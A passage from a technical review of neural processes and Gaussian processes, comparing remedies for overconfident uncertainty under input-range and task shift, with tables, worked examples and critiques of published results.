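$$w_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\|h(x) - h(x_i)\| / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\|h(x) - h(x_j)\| / \sqrt{d}\big)}$$

The model has the usual latent variable shared by all queries, plus a *local* latent variable for each query. The attention weights determine how much each context point contributes to the local variable's distribution.

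### Detecting unfamiliar images

Venkataramanan and Denzler trained the model to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether its predictions could separate CIFAR-10 images from those in three other data sets. SVHN contains house numbers, while CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain photographs from other sets of classes. The table gives the AUPR in percent.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary classifier | Attentive neural process | Distance-informed neural process |
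|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 76.34 | 93.69 | 97.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.96 | 87.11 | 90.58 |
| TinyImageNet | 74.72 | 86.34 | 90.04 |

On the house numbers, the distance-informed model's predictions had an average entropy of 2.28 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.21. The model also had a lower calibration error (0.011 against 0.020) and slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the attentive model.

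Without the penalty on the singular values, the AUPR for CIFAR-100 fell from 90.58 to 87.85, about the level of the attentive model, and the calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.042.

Unlike the range-shift tests, these experiments used the same rule for assigning labels to images in every training task, so the network could learn the rule once and had little need for the context set. Increasing the context from 50 to 500 images barely changed the accuracy or the AUPR. The results therefore show how the model responds to images unlike its training data, but give little evidence about queries far from the context of a new task.

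### Whether distance explains the result

Venkataramanan and Denzler attribute the higher uncertainty to the attention weights. They argue that these weights tend towards zero when a query is far from the context, so the distribution of the local latent variable approaches a standard normal, which carries no information.

This cannot be right for the weights as defined, because they always add up to 1. Suppose the encodings are one-dimensional and two context points lie at 0 and 1. A query at 3 gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and so does a query at 1,000, because the weights depend only on the difference between the two distances. The local latent variable therefore has the same distribution at both queries.

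The distribution would not become a standard normal if the weights went to zero, either. In the published formula, the variance is the sum of $\exp(w_i s_i)$ over the context points, where $w_i$ is the weight of point $i$ and $s_i$ is a number the network computes from that point. If all the weights were zero, every term would be 1, and the 100 context images in the experiments would give a variance of 100, rather than the 1 of a standard normal.

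The researchers' ablation is also evidence against the explanation. The AUPR for CIFAR-100 was 90.59 with only the shared latent variable and 90.56 with only the local one, so the local variable does not account for the better detection. It may matter more for calibration, since the calibration error was 0.016 with the local variable alone and 0.046 with the shared one alone.

A more plausible cause is the encoding $h(x)$, which the decoder also receives. If the penalty prevents feature collapse, unfamiliar images can reach the decoder with unfamiliar encodings. But the decoder need not be less confident about them, because it has no training examples with such encodings, just as an ordinary neural process has none in a new region.

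The encoder also may not preserve distances well. With a lower limit of 0.1 per layer, three layers can shrink a distance by a factor of 1,000 without any penalty. For images, the encoder reduces 3,072 pixel values to 256 numbers, so some different images must have the same encoding. When the researchers pushed all the singular values towards exactly 1, the AUPR fell to 88.73 and the calibration error rose to 0.031. Pixel-by-pixel distance also identified unfamiliar digits poorly in D'Angelo and Henning's experiments, so preserving it exactly may not be desirable.

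Part of the penalty's benefit may come from general regularization. Adding it to a ConvNP raised the log-likelihood on smooth one-dimensional functions from 0.61 to 0.70. In the researchers' plots of one-dimensional functions, the distance-informed model's error bars did widen outside the training range, where the attentive model's were often too narrow. The researchers acknowledge that their model can still be overconfident there.

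In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that estimate uncertainty in a single pass, including several that constrain distances in a similar way. These methods detected unfamiliar data sets well but were poorly calibrated when the data shifted gradually. Venkataramanan and Denzler tested detection on entirely different data sets and calibration on ordinary test images, so their results do not show how well calibrated their method is under gradual shift. A hospital would face such a shift if it bought a new X-ray machine whose images were slightly blurrier. The model should then keep making predictions but lower its confidence to match its accuracy.

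## Functions unlike those used in training

Translation equivariance lets a neural process apply a learned pattern in a new input region, but it does not help under task shift, when the new function follows a different pattern. A network trained on patients whose blood values changed slowly can give error bars that are far too narrow for a patient whose value swings several times a day, even halfway between two readings taken at hours covered by the training data.

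### Smooth functions in training, periodic ones in the test

In *Bootstrapping Neural Processes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained several models on samples from Gaussian processes with a squared-exponential kernel. Inputs ranged from −2 to 2, and length scales from 0.1 to 0.6. They then tested the models on rougher functions from a Matérn kernel, on periodic functions, and on smooth functions with heavy-tailed noise, which produces occasional large outliers. The table gives the log-likelihood at the queries.

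| Model | Smooth (as in training) | Matérn | Periodic | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNP | 0.45 | 0.21 | −1.75 | −1.53 |
| Ensemble of five CNPs | 0.52 | 0.31 | −1.38 | −1.13 |
| Bootstrapped CNP | 0.53 | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.63 |
| Attentive CNP | 0.84 | 0.65 | −5.90 | −2.24 |
| Ensemble of five attentive CNPs | 0.85 | 0.67 | −4.60 | −1.99 |
| Bootstrapped attentive CNP | 0.85 | 0.67 | −3.28 | −1.72 |

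The periodic functions had an average variance of about 0.37. A model that ignored the context and always predicted a mean of 0 with this variance would score about −0.9, better than every model in the table.

The attentive CNP did worse than the plain CNP because it had learned more about smooth functions. Two neighboring context points almost determine a smooth function's values between them, so narrow error bars are correct there. A periodic function can complete a whole cycle in the same gap. The plain CNP had not learned to use its context points as closely, and its wider error bars happened to suit the periodic functions better. Its average predicted variance on them was 0.23, against 0.16 for the attentive CNP. Both networks predicted more variance for these unfamiliar context sets than for smooth functions, where the variances were 0.07 and 0.06 respectively, but the increase was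 too small.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest that these networks can output, a prediction that misses by 0.4 scores −6.6.

Exact Bayesian updating can fail in the same way. In *GP-CONVCNP* (Petersen, Köhler and colleagues, 2021), a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel scored −8.03 on weakly periodic functions, while one with the correct kernel scored 1.88. The more accurately a network imitates the posterior for smooth functions, the closer it comes to this failure. This could explain why Nguyen and Grover's transformer likewise did better than a CNP on familiar functions and worse on periodic ones.

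The ranking does not reverse under every task shift. The attentive CNP kept its lead on the Matérn functions, which are only somewhat rougher than the training functions. It also led, with a score of 0.83 to the plain CNP's 0.50, when Lee and colleagues trained models to complete images from ten classes of handwritten characters and tested them on 37 other classes. Letters are made of strokes much like those in digits, so most of what the network had learned still applied.

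An ensemble of five attentive CNPs did only slightly better on the periodic functions than a single one, although it had five times as many weights. All five had learned from smooth functions, so they tended to make the same mistake.

### Bootstrapping the context set

Lee and colleagues wanted the error bars to widen when a model fits its context set poorly. Their method resamples the context set at prediction time and runs the same network on each version, in four steps:

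1. Draw a random resample of the context pairs, with replacement, and let the network predict the output at every original context input. Call these predictions $\hat\mu_i$ and their standard deviations $\hat\sigma_i$.
2. Compute the standardized residuals, $\varepsilon_i = (y_i - \hat\mu_i)/\hat\sigma_i$.
3. Shuffle the residuals by drawing from them at random, and build an artificial context set with the outputs $\tilde y_i = \hat\mu_i + \hat\sigma_i \tilde\varepsilon_i$.
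4. Encode the artificial context set and pass it to the decoder together with the encoding of the real one.

The final prediction averages the results of many such rounds (four in training and 50 in the tests).

Suppose the network predicts 3.0 ± 0.1 at one context input. If the residuals have their usual size, the artificial readings there mostly fall between 2.8 and 3.2. If the network fits badly and has residuals of around ±5 standard deviations, the artificial readings are near 2.5 or 3.5. The artificial context sets then differ more from one another, and so do the predictions based on them. Lee and colleagues offer this as an intuition, without a theorem to support it.

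The first step matters because every training function is smooth, so training would otherwise produce few large residuals. A resample leaves out some context points, and the network may predict these badly even on a familiar function. Without this step, the attentive version's score on periodic functions fell from −3.43 to −4.51 (the −3.43 differs slightly from the full model's score in the table because it comes from a separate set of runs). Bootstrapping a network trained in the ordinary way gave −3.73 and slightly worsened the predictions for smooth functions.

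Bootstrapping widened the error bars only modestly. On periodic functions, the attentive version's average variance was 0.18, compared with 0.16 without bootstrapping. One variant gave the decoder only the artificial context sets. Without attention, this variant scored −0.85 on periodic functions, slightly better than ignoring the context would, but its score on smooth functions dropped from 0.52 to 0.46.

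The added caution also worsens calibration on familiar functions. Lee and colleagues measured calibration by summing the squared gaps between stated and actual coverage. On periodic functions, the bootstrapped attentive model had an error of 0.23, against 0.40 for an attentive model with a latent variable. On smooth functions, the bootstrapped model had the larger error, 0.26 against 0.14, because it was underconfident.

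For the unfamiliar handwritten characters, the attentive latent model scored 0.89, and bootstrapping raised the score to 0.94. Bootstrapping did not widen the error bars, so the improvement must have another cause, as the researchers acknowledge.

### A Gaussian process in front of a convolutional network

In a ConvCNP, the input to the convolutional network is a sum of bumps. Petersen and colleagues replaced this sum with a sample from a Gaussian process posterior. Training adjusts the Gaussian process's length scale and noise level along with the network's weights. To make a prediction, the model draws several posterior samples, runs the convolutional network on each and averages the results.

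The samples nearly coincide close to the readings. They differ in a long gap between readings, so the network receives different curves and its predictions can spread out. Petersen and colleagues also expect the randomness to reduce overfitting, as adding noise to the inputs often does.

In GP-ConvCNP, the Gaussian process's posterior variance does not depend on the context outputs, so its samples don't spread out more when the kernel fits badly. If the combined model widens its error bars for an unfamiliar function, the convolutional network must do this based on the shape of the samples.

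In a mild test of task shift, Petersen and colleagues trained models on hourly temperatures from cities in the United States and Canada and tested them on cities in Israel. They rescaled each city's temperatures to the same mean and spread. Given readings from the first half of a month, the GP-ConvCNP predicted the second half with a log-likelihood of −1.19, compared with −1.26 for the ConvCNP. The difference disappeared when the context points covered the whole month. A Gaussian process with a strictly periodic kernel scored −46.6 on the second half. This kernel captures the daily cycle but requires each day to repeat the last exactly, so it gives narrow error bars.

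The Gaussian process's extra computation did not slow the combined model on short time series, but on images the model took about 1.5 times as long as a ConvCNP.

### A weaker pull on the latent variable

*Rényi Neural Processes* (Wang, Zhao and Bonilla, 2024) changes the training objective instead of the network. The KL term in the variational objective pulls $q(z \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{T})$ towards $q(z \mid \mathcal{D})$, the latent distribution based on the context alone. Wang and colleagues call $q(z \mid \mathcal{D})$ a prior and point out that it is only the encoder's approximation. If it is wrong, the KL term can make $q(z \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{T})$ wrong too, even though that distribution is based on more data. This "prior misspecification" comes from the model itself, so it can occur even when the test functions resemble the training functions.

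They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right)^{1-\alpha}\right]$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Applied to the latent neural process, it gives the objective

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{T})}\left[\left(\frac{q(z \mid \mathcal{D})\prod_j p(y_j \mid x_j, z)}{q(z \mid \mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{T})}\right)^{1-\alpha}\right]$$

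With $\alpha = 0$, the objective is the log-likelihood that Foong and colleagues recommended estimating directly, and with $\alpha$ near 1 it is the variational objective. Values in between weaken the pull. With $\alpha = 0.7$, which Wang and colleagues used for latent models, a density ratio of 100 has the effect of a ratio of about 4.

This remedy and bootstrapping address different faults. In one example, the researchers trained an attentive model on smooth functions and gave it context sets from a Matérn function. The old objective had inflated the variance of the latent distribution and smoothed the predictions too much, and the new one made the distribution narrower. A model that fits its context points better can predict an unfamiliar function better, but this objective does not train it to be more uncertain about one.

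The main experiments on task shift used a transformer neural process, which has no latent variable. For such models, Wang and colleagues give the loss

$$\frac{1}{(\alpha-1)N}\sum_{n} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \mathcal{D})^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent comes out of the logarithm as a factor of $1-\alpha$, which cancels against $\alpha - 1$ and leaves the ordinary negative log-likelihood for any $\alpha$. Yet the reported gains were large. On unfamiliar handwritten characters, for example, the score rose from −0.20 to 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.15 across five runs. Either the code differs from the formula or the gains came from something else, so these results are weak evidence for the Rényi divergence.

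### More weight on the hard cases

Liu, Jing and Yu, in *Neural Processes with Stability*, define a stable model as one whose training error is likely to be close to its error on new tasks. Their procedure first trains a neural process in the ordinary way and finds the points that the model predicts better than average. It divides a random selection of points, mostly these easy ones, into $K$ groups. It then trains the model again on a weighted sum of losses, one for the full data and one for the data with each group removed. With three groups and equal weights, a point in one of the groups counts about three quarters as much as any other point, so the second round of training emphasizes difficult points more.

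Liu and colleagues offer a proof that removing easy points makes the model more stable, but it assumes that the gap between training error and true error averages zero both with and without those points. These assumptions cannot both hold, because removing easy points raises the average training error. The theorem also compares training tasks only with new tasks from the same distribution, so even a sound proof would not cover tasks from a different one.

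When an attentive model trained on smooth functions was tested on periodic ones, the procedure raised its score from −4.23 to −3.33, compared with −3.54 for bootstrapping. A ConvCNP improved from −4.02 to −3.15. Its starting score was only slightly better than the attentive model's, which is consistent with translation equivariance offering little protection against a new kind of function.

The researchers also added Gaussian noise with variance 1 to some of the data. The table gives scores for smooth functions, both without noise and with noise on 15% of the data.

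| Model | No added noise | Noise on 15% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNP | 0.433 | 0.285 | 0.148 |
| CNP, stability training | 0.473 | 0.328 | 0.145 |
| Attentive | 0.576 | 0.415 | 0.161 |
| Attentive, stability training | 0.599 | 0.436 | 0.164 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method makes neural processes much more robust. However, noise reduced the retrained models' performance about as much as it reduced the originals'. The retrained models still performed better with noise because they already performed better without it, and that advantage may simply come from a second round of training.

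### Hares and lynx

Researchers have tried all of these remedies on one real case of task shift. Around 1900, the Hudson's Bay Company recorded how many hare and lynx pelts it traded each year, and both numbers rose and fell in cycles. The Lotka–Volterra model is a standard description of such populations. In its random version, lynx are born and hares are eaten at rates proportional to the product of the two populations, while hares breed and lynx die at rates proportional to their own numbers. Researchers train a neural process on thousands of simulated populations and test it on the pelt record.

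The simulations cannot match the record exactly. Real animals face weather, disease and other predators, and the number of pelts traded also depended on trappers and prices. The table gives log-likelihoods at the queries for simulated populations and for the record.

| Comparison | Model | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Attentive, with latent variable | 1.83 | −7.81 |
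| | Ensemble of five attentive CNPs | 1.87 | −5.44 |
| | Bootstrapped attentive CNP | 1.86 | −5.47 |
| | Bootstrapped CNP | −0.01 | −2.94 |
| Petersen and colleagues | ConvCNP | 1.37 | −23.54 |
| | GP-ConvCNP | 1.34 | −5.38 |
| Wang and colleagues | Transformer, ordinary objective | 1.98 | −4.44 |
| | Transformer, Rényi objective | 2.12 | −3.63 |
| Liu and colleagues | Attentive | 1.83 | −7.80 |
| | Attentive, stability training | 1.88 | −5.25 |
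| Venkataramanan and Denzler | Attentive | 1.59 | −5.00 |
| | Distance-informed | 1.71 | −2.97 |

Log-likelihoods from different papers are not comparable, because the papers simulated different populations and scaled the pelt numbers differently. An attentive model scored about −7.8 on the pelt record in two papers, −5.0 in a third and −29.7 in Petersen and colleagues' experiments. Scaling alone can shift the scores considerably, since multiplying an output by ten lowers its log-likelihood by 2.3.

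In each paper, the remedy improved the score on the real record but hardly changed the score on simulated populations. The simulated scores therefore did not predict how much the models would differ on real data. The distance-informed model, whose encoder roughly preserves distances between inputs, had the best results in its comparison, but its score still fell from 1.71 on simulated populations to −2.97 on the real record.

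Venkataramanan and Denzler also included an exact Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. It scored 0.70 on the simulated populations, below all the neural processes, and the researchers report that it also did worse overall. They attribute this to the small number of context points. The kernel probably contributed too, since it contains no information about population cycles, which the neural processes had seen in every training task.

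Lee and colleagues rescaled each context set to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the sum of the log-likelihoods for hares and lynx. A trivial method that ignored the years and always predicted the mean and standard deviation of the context outputs would score about −2.9. The bootstrapped CNP scored −2.94 and the attentive models scored much lower, so none of them benefited on the real record from having learned about population cycles.

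The GP-ConvCNP's large improvement also needs qualification. The ConvCNP's score had a standard deviation of 12.4 across five training runs, and both scores come from predictions for one continuous stretch of years. When context points and queries were drawn at random from the whole record, the ConvCNP scored −28.8 and the GP-ConvCNP scored −19.3. The GP-ConvCNP was slightly less accurate than the ConvCNP at the context points in both tests, so its lead probably comes from wider error bars.

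Stability training did not help every architecture. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the ConvCNP scored −5.34 on the record with ordinary training and −5.35 with stability training.

### A wrong prior that fits the context

At prediction time, the context set is the only evidence these models have about the new function. Bootstrapping directly measures how badly the network fits the context set, while the other remedies change how the network uses it. All of these methods can respond to an unfamiliar function only if its context set looks unfamiliar.

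An ordinary residual bootstrap does not improve the prediction when the model has only one reading. Suppose an ideal model of noisy lines receives a reading of 1 at $x = 1$ from the parabola $y = x^2$, a reading that a straight line could also produce. The bootstrap has only one residual to draw from, so every artificial context set is identical to the real one. The prediction at $x = 10$ therefore remains 9.90 ± 1.00, although the true value is 100.

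A second reading of 4 at $x = 2$ reveals the misfit. The standardized residuals are −7.3 and 3.0, far larger than the model predicts, and the bootstrap changes the prediction from 17.96 ± 0.46 to 16.3 ± 3.0. The new error bar is better, although the true value is still 28 standard deviations away. The residuals show that the line is wrong near the readings, but they don't show how far the function departs from it at $x = 10$.

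A flexible network can also fit its context points closely, which makes the misfit harder to detect. On the hare and lynx record, the attentive CNP's log-likelihood was 1.77 at the context points and −8.01 at the queries. Resampling partly solves this problem, because the network has to predict the points that a resample leaves out. But those points usually lie among the remaining ones, so they provide little information about queries beyond the context's range.

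*Test Time Scaling for Neural Processes* (Lee, 2025) uses more computation at prediction time to repeatedly refine samples of the latent variable and bring them closer to the true posterior. This can reduce amortization error, but that posterior still depends on the prior learned in training, so the extra computation adds no evidence about functions unlike those used in training.

Suppose a patient's blood value follows a typical straight line for 12 hours and then starts to swing because of a new drug. The early readings fit the learned prior, with residuals of the usual size, so nothing in them would lead any of the remedies to widen the error bar at hour 48. A network could have learned to widen it if its training tasks had included such patients.

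## How much data each method needs

Papers often call a method sample-efficient without specifying which samples they count. A neural process may predict a patient's blood values well from three readings (the context set), but only after training on the curves of thousands of earlier patients (the training functions). A Gaussian process may need fifteen readings from the new patient but no data from earlier patients.

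Data from earlier patients helps most when a new patient has few readings. Suppose a blood value is constant within each patient and varies across patients with a standard deviation of 1, while each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of a patient's level from $n$ readings alone has a variance of $4/n$. Knowing the distribution across patients can reduce this to $4/(n+4)$, the same variance that four extra readings would give. This knowledge lowers the variance from 4 to 0.8 after one reading, but only from 0.040 to 0.038 after 100 readings.

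A learned prior is most valuable when the functions resemble one another, the readings are noisy and the context set is small. Gaussian processes and ensembles do not need training functions. A Gaussian process can work with a small context set if its kernel suits the function, but an ensemble usually needs more points.

### Penicillin in ten batches

*Meta-Learning for Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimisation of Fed-Batch Processes* (Langdon, Patrón and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural process with Gaussian processes on a simulated penicillin reactor. In a fed-batch process, the operator adds nutrients during the reaction. Each method was used to find the feed rate, starting mixture and stopping time that gave the highest profit. Because each batch is expensive, the researchers mainly counted how many batches each method used.

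The neural process has a latent state that evolves according to a learned differential equation. It was trained on simulated reactors whose six reaction parameters varied by up to 5% around published values. The Gaussian processes had a mean of zero and a squared-exponential kernel, and received data only from the reactor being optimized. On a reactor from the middle of the training range, the neural process found about as good a recipe in 10 batches as the Gaussian processes did in 20.

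The result depends on how the methods are compared. The paper reports that the neural process did worse by number of measurements or total running time. It also needed much more computation for each step of the search. Because the Gaussian processes caught up as data accumulated, the paper suggests starting with the neural process and switching to a Gaussian process later.

Langdon and colleagues also tested reactors whose parameters were 50% above or below the published values. The neural process found worse recipes for these reactors and was less reliable, but it was still ahead of the Gaussian processes after 10 batches. They think it had learned which variables influence which, and that these relationships held when the reaction rates changed. However, the same equations generated the training and test reactors, so the experiment didn't test, for example, a reactor with an unknown side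 reaction.

The comparison also gave only the neural process access to the simulator. Its better results may therefore reflect information about the reactor from the simulator more than any general advantage of neural processes. A fairer baseline would be a Gaussian process with a prior also learned from the simulations.

### Learning a prior from a few tasks

Many hospitals have records of only a few dozen comparable patients. In the constant blood value example, suppose the modeler knows the exact levels of only five earlier patients and estimates the spread across patients by maximum likelihood. In about one case in eight, the estimate is less than half the true standard deviation. The modeler then treats the prior as worth at least 16 readings when it is worth four, so the error bars for a new patient are too narrow. With 100 earlier patients, an error this large almost never happens.

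A flexible network can make worse mistakes than this, because it can fit the peculiarities of its training tasks. This is called *meta-overfitting*. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, tried to prevent it in a Gaussian process whose mean function and kernel are neural networks. Let $\phi$ be the weights of these networks, and let task $i$ have $m_i$ points with inputs $X_i$ and outputs $\mathbf{y}_i$. The method looks for weights with a high value of

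$$\log P(\phi) + \sum_i \frac{1}{m_i + 1}\,\log p(\mathbf{y}_i \mid X_i, \phi)$$

The first term is a *hyper-prior*, a prior over priors, which favors small weights and therefore simple mean functions and kernels. The second is the Gaussian process's log marginal likelihood, summed over the training tasks. A task's log-likelihood tends to grow with its number of points, and dividing by $m_i + 1$ cancels this growth. A task with 1,000 readings therefore counts for about as much as a task with ten, and only more tasks can outweigh the hyper-prior. The method keeps several good settings of $\phi$ and averages their predictions.

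The researchers derived this objective from a theorem that bounds the expected error on new tasks from the same source but does not cover task shift.

They compared the method with several others on five sets of tasks. The laser tasks are tuning runs of a Swiss X-ray laser, and the sensor tasks are temperature records from different places in a building. In the last two rows, each task is a patient in intensive care, and the output is either a coma score or the hematocrit, the proportion of red cells in the blood. The "several networks" are similar to an ensemble, but are trained together on one task by a method that keeps them different from one another. Each cell gives the root mean squared error on new tasks, followed by the calibration error, here the average gap between stated and observed frequencies at 20 confidence levels.

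| Tasks | Training tasks | Ordinary GP | Several networks | Neural process | GP with learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 5 | 0.876; 0.135 | 0.529; 0.085 | 0.471; 0.131 | 0.376; 0.038 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 0.275; 0.087 | 0.327; 0.055 | 0.224; 0.057 | 0.209; 0.056 |
| Sensors | 36 | 0.276; 0.119 | 0.109; 0.179 | 0.079; 0.210 | 0.065; 0.098 |
| Coma score | 100 | 2.240; 0.268 | 2.664; 0.277 | 2.056; 0.299 | 1.498; 0.262 |
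| Hematocrit | 100 | 2.768; 0.277 | 3.938; 0.307 | 2.594; 0.319 | 2.361; 0.296 |

The neural process predicted more accurately than the ordinary Gaussian process on all five datasets, even with only five training tasks. But its calibration was worse on three of the datasets, including both hospital datasets. Training on 100 patients thus improved the predicted values without making the error bars more trustworthy. The neural process tested was the original latent version, and newer architectures might do better.

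The networks trained on one task had larger errors than the ordinary Gaussian process on the hospital data, where patients had 4 to 24 readings. They had smaller errors on the laser and sensor data, where each new task had well over 100 context points and at least ten input variables. This fits the usual expectation that networks need more points than Gaussian processes but handle many input variables better.

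The Gaussian process with a learned prior had the lowest error in every row, and the hyper-prior was essential to this. A similar Gaussian process without a hyper-prior had an error of 0.974 on the laser data, which is worse than learning nothing from the other tasks. In synthetic experiments, the version without a hyper-prior also did much better on its training tasks than on new ones when it had fewer than about 100 training tasks. This gap disappeared as the number of training tasks grew.

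Rothfuss and colleagues also applied a Bayesian neural network version of their method to a search for peptides that bind to a given variant of an immune-system protein, a step in vaccine design. They learned the prior from five variants and tested it on a sixth, the most genetically different. With this prior, the search found good peptides much faster than with a standard one, so a prior learned from only five tasks can help with a somewhat unfamiliar task.

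### Simulated training functions

A simulator can supply as many training functions as a neural process needs, but the network then also learns the simulator's simplifications. Scholz, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Sim2Real for Environmental Neural Processes*, measured the effect on maps of air temperature over Germany, where the map at each moment is a function from location to temperature. They first trained a ConvCNP on a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, on a grid of about 25 kilometers. They then continued training it on data from real weather stations (*fine-tuning*) and tested it at 53 other stations.

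Without fine-tuning, the model's error bars were too narrow near the context stations. A grid cell averages out local effects such as a passing cloud, so the simulated temperatures vary less over short distances than real ones. Fine-tuning on 500 stations widened the error bars on average, especially where readings from neighboring stations differed.

The researchers varied the number of stations and the number of moments. With 500 stations, fine-tuning improved the predictions even with only 16 moments, or about 8,000 readings. With 20 stations, it did not improve them even with 10,000 moments, or about 200,000 readings. The simulation was wrong about short distances, and widely spaced stations provide little information about those distances, even when readings from more moments are added.

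Pretraining on simulations also helped little when real data were plentiful. With 500 stations and 10,000 moments, a model trained only on real data did about as well as a pretrained one. Scholz and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so the exact crossover points are uncertain.

After fine-tuning, the model still made odd predictions in small patches around the stations, because training had never scored it on queries so close to a context point. This is a range shift in the distances between points, and translation equivariance does not protect against it.

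The amount of real data needed for fine-tuning also depends on how the simulator differs from reality. In experiments with artificial functions, Scholz and colleagues compared retraining the whole network with adjusting only its scaling factors and offsets (under 0.1% of the weights in the weather model). When only the noise level differed from the simulation, adjusting the scaling factors and offsets worked better, even with 1,024 real tasks. When the real functions varied over much shorter distances than the simulated ones, they had to retrain the whole network, which takes more data.

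A later experiment shows how much simulated training can reduce the need for real demonstrations. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) taught a robot arm to move a chess king. After training on 128 real demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in 2 of 25 trials. When it had first trained on 10,000 simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 18 of 25. The experiment did not measure the controller's uncertainty, so it cannot show whether the controller would have recognized an unfamiliar situation.

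### Can enough variety remove task shift?

If the training tasks were varied enough, perhaps no new function would be unfamiliar. But suppose a network trains on only five noisy straight lines through the origin, with slopes of −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5, and learns to give all other slopes zero probability. After a reading of 1 at $x = 1$, the best-fitting of these slopes is 0.7, so the network predicts 7.0 ± 0.2 at $x = 10$. With slopes drawn from the full normal distribution, the correct prediction is 9.90 ± 1.00. In this example, training on too few functions shifts the mean and makes the error bar five times too narrow.

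*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* finds the point at which transformers stop behaving this way. The researchers used linear functions of eight inputs, with weights drawn from a normal distribution. The network received up to 16 noisy examples of a function. Its training set contained a fixed number of functions, with many different sets of examples from each.

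Increasing the number of samples per function made the network worse at new functions when it was trained on few functions, because it learned those more precisely, but better when it was trained on enough of them. The switch occurred between 16,384 and 32,768 training functions for an eight-layer transformer, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller four-layer one. This threshold roughly doubled when the number of inputs doubled. Covering the space of possible functions would take exponentially more functions, so the larger networks must have learned a general rule.

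Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. In the smaller networks below the threshold, predictions for new functions improved and then got worse during training, so stopping early would have helped.

These thresholds show how many training functions the network needs to learn the normal distribution those functions came from. They do not show that variety protects against task shift, since the new functions came from the same distribution. The networks also predicted only a value, without an error bar.

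Goddard and colleagues tested transformers on linear functions from outside the training distribution. Each function had ten inputs and a weight vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The training functions came from a cap around one pole, and the hardest test functions came from near the opposite pole. Transformers trained on caps with a half-angle below about 120° did well only inside or near the cap. Those trained on wider caps did equally well everywhere on the sphere. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135°.

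In ten dimensions, the unseen region is smaller than one might expect from the angle, since a cap of 120° covers 94% of the sphere's surface and one of 135° covers more than 99%. But the threshold was also about 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers 75%, so coverage alone does not explain the result. The transformers did better than exact Bayesian inference with the cap as the prior, which would give no probability to functions outside it.

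This generality came with worse performance on small context sets. Within their own caps, networks trained on narrow caps predicted better from a few examples than least squares, the standard way to fit a line without a prior. Networks trained on wide caps did about as well as least squares. A more varied training set thus protects against more kinds of task shift but gives the network a weaker prior, so it needs more points from each new function.

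Training functions must be numerous as well as varied. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, each on between 4 and 2,048 functions drawn from caps of different sizes. When a wide cap contained only a few training functions, the networks failed even on new functions from that cap.

Goddard and colleagues also cite failures under other shifts. Hill and coworkers found that transformers could not predict linear functions whose weight vectors were perpendicular to those in training. Yadlowsky and coworkers found that transformers mostly failed on new kinds of function, even after training on a varied mixture. Transformers also failed when Ahuja and Lopez-Paz shifted the inputs, and Goddard and colleagues suspect that the training inputs varied too little. Varied training tasks help only with shifts in the properties that were varied.

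### Uncertainty as a sign of enough tasks

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) looked for a way to recognize the transition without knowing the right answers. Their transformer had to infer the rule $z = ax + by$ in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Each pair $(a, b)$ was one task. They trained on 32 to 512 tasks and estimated uncertainty about the network's weights with two approximate Bayesian methods.

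With 256 or more training tasks, the network solved new tasks when the inputs were familiar. When the inputs were also new, it needed the largest numbers of training tasks and suitable settings. The estimated epistemic uncertainty also fell sharply at 256 tasks, so a designer could compute it on unlabeled tasks and treat a sharp drop as a hint that the training set has become varied enough.

This epistemic uncertainty measures how much predictions differ between plausible sets of weights, not uncertainty about $a$ and $b$. If every set of weights spreads probability across the same candidate rules, the decomposition counts that spread as aleatoric. This would explain why the aleatoric estimate fell as the context grew, even though the arithmetic contains no noise.

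Low epistemic uncertainty is also ambiguous. Qchohi and Rossi support their findings with a simplified linear model, in which epistemic uncertainty is highest when a prediction is equally likely to be right or wrong, and low when predictions are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. To tell the last two cases apart, a designer would have to see the uncertainty rise and then fall during training. The experiments cover one kind of arithmetic, and the researchers advise caution about more complex problems.

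### When to fit a Gaussian process to one data set

Nobody has a general formula for the number of training functions a neural process needs. Young calls this an open problem and adds that more tasks cannot help a CNP that cannot represent the right predictions. Generating more synthetic tasks reduces a PFN's estimation error but cannot fix a program that generates the wrong functions.

A Gaussian process fitted to one data set is a better choice than a neural process when there are no related functions to train on and no simulator that resembles the real process. It is also safer when the new function can be measured many times, because a learned prior then helps little and can still do harm if it is wrong. Both recommendations apply when there are few input variables and something is known about how smoothly the function varies. With dozens of inputs and plenty of data, an ensemble is more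 promising.

For five to a hundred related functions, *PACOH* suggests compromising by keeping the Gaussian process but learning its mean and kernel under a strong hyper-prior. A neural process is attractive with thousands of real functions, or with a good simulator and some real data to correct it, particularly if each new measurement is expensive.

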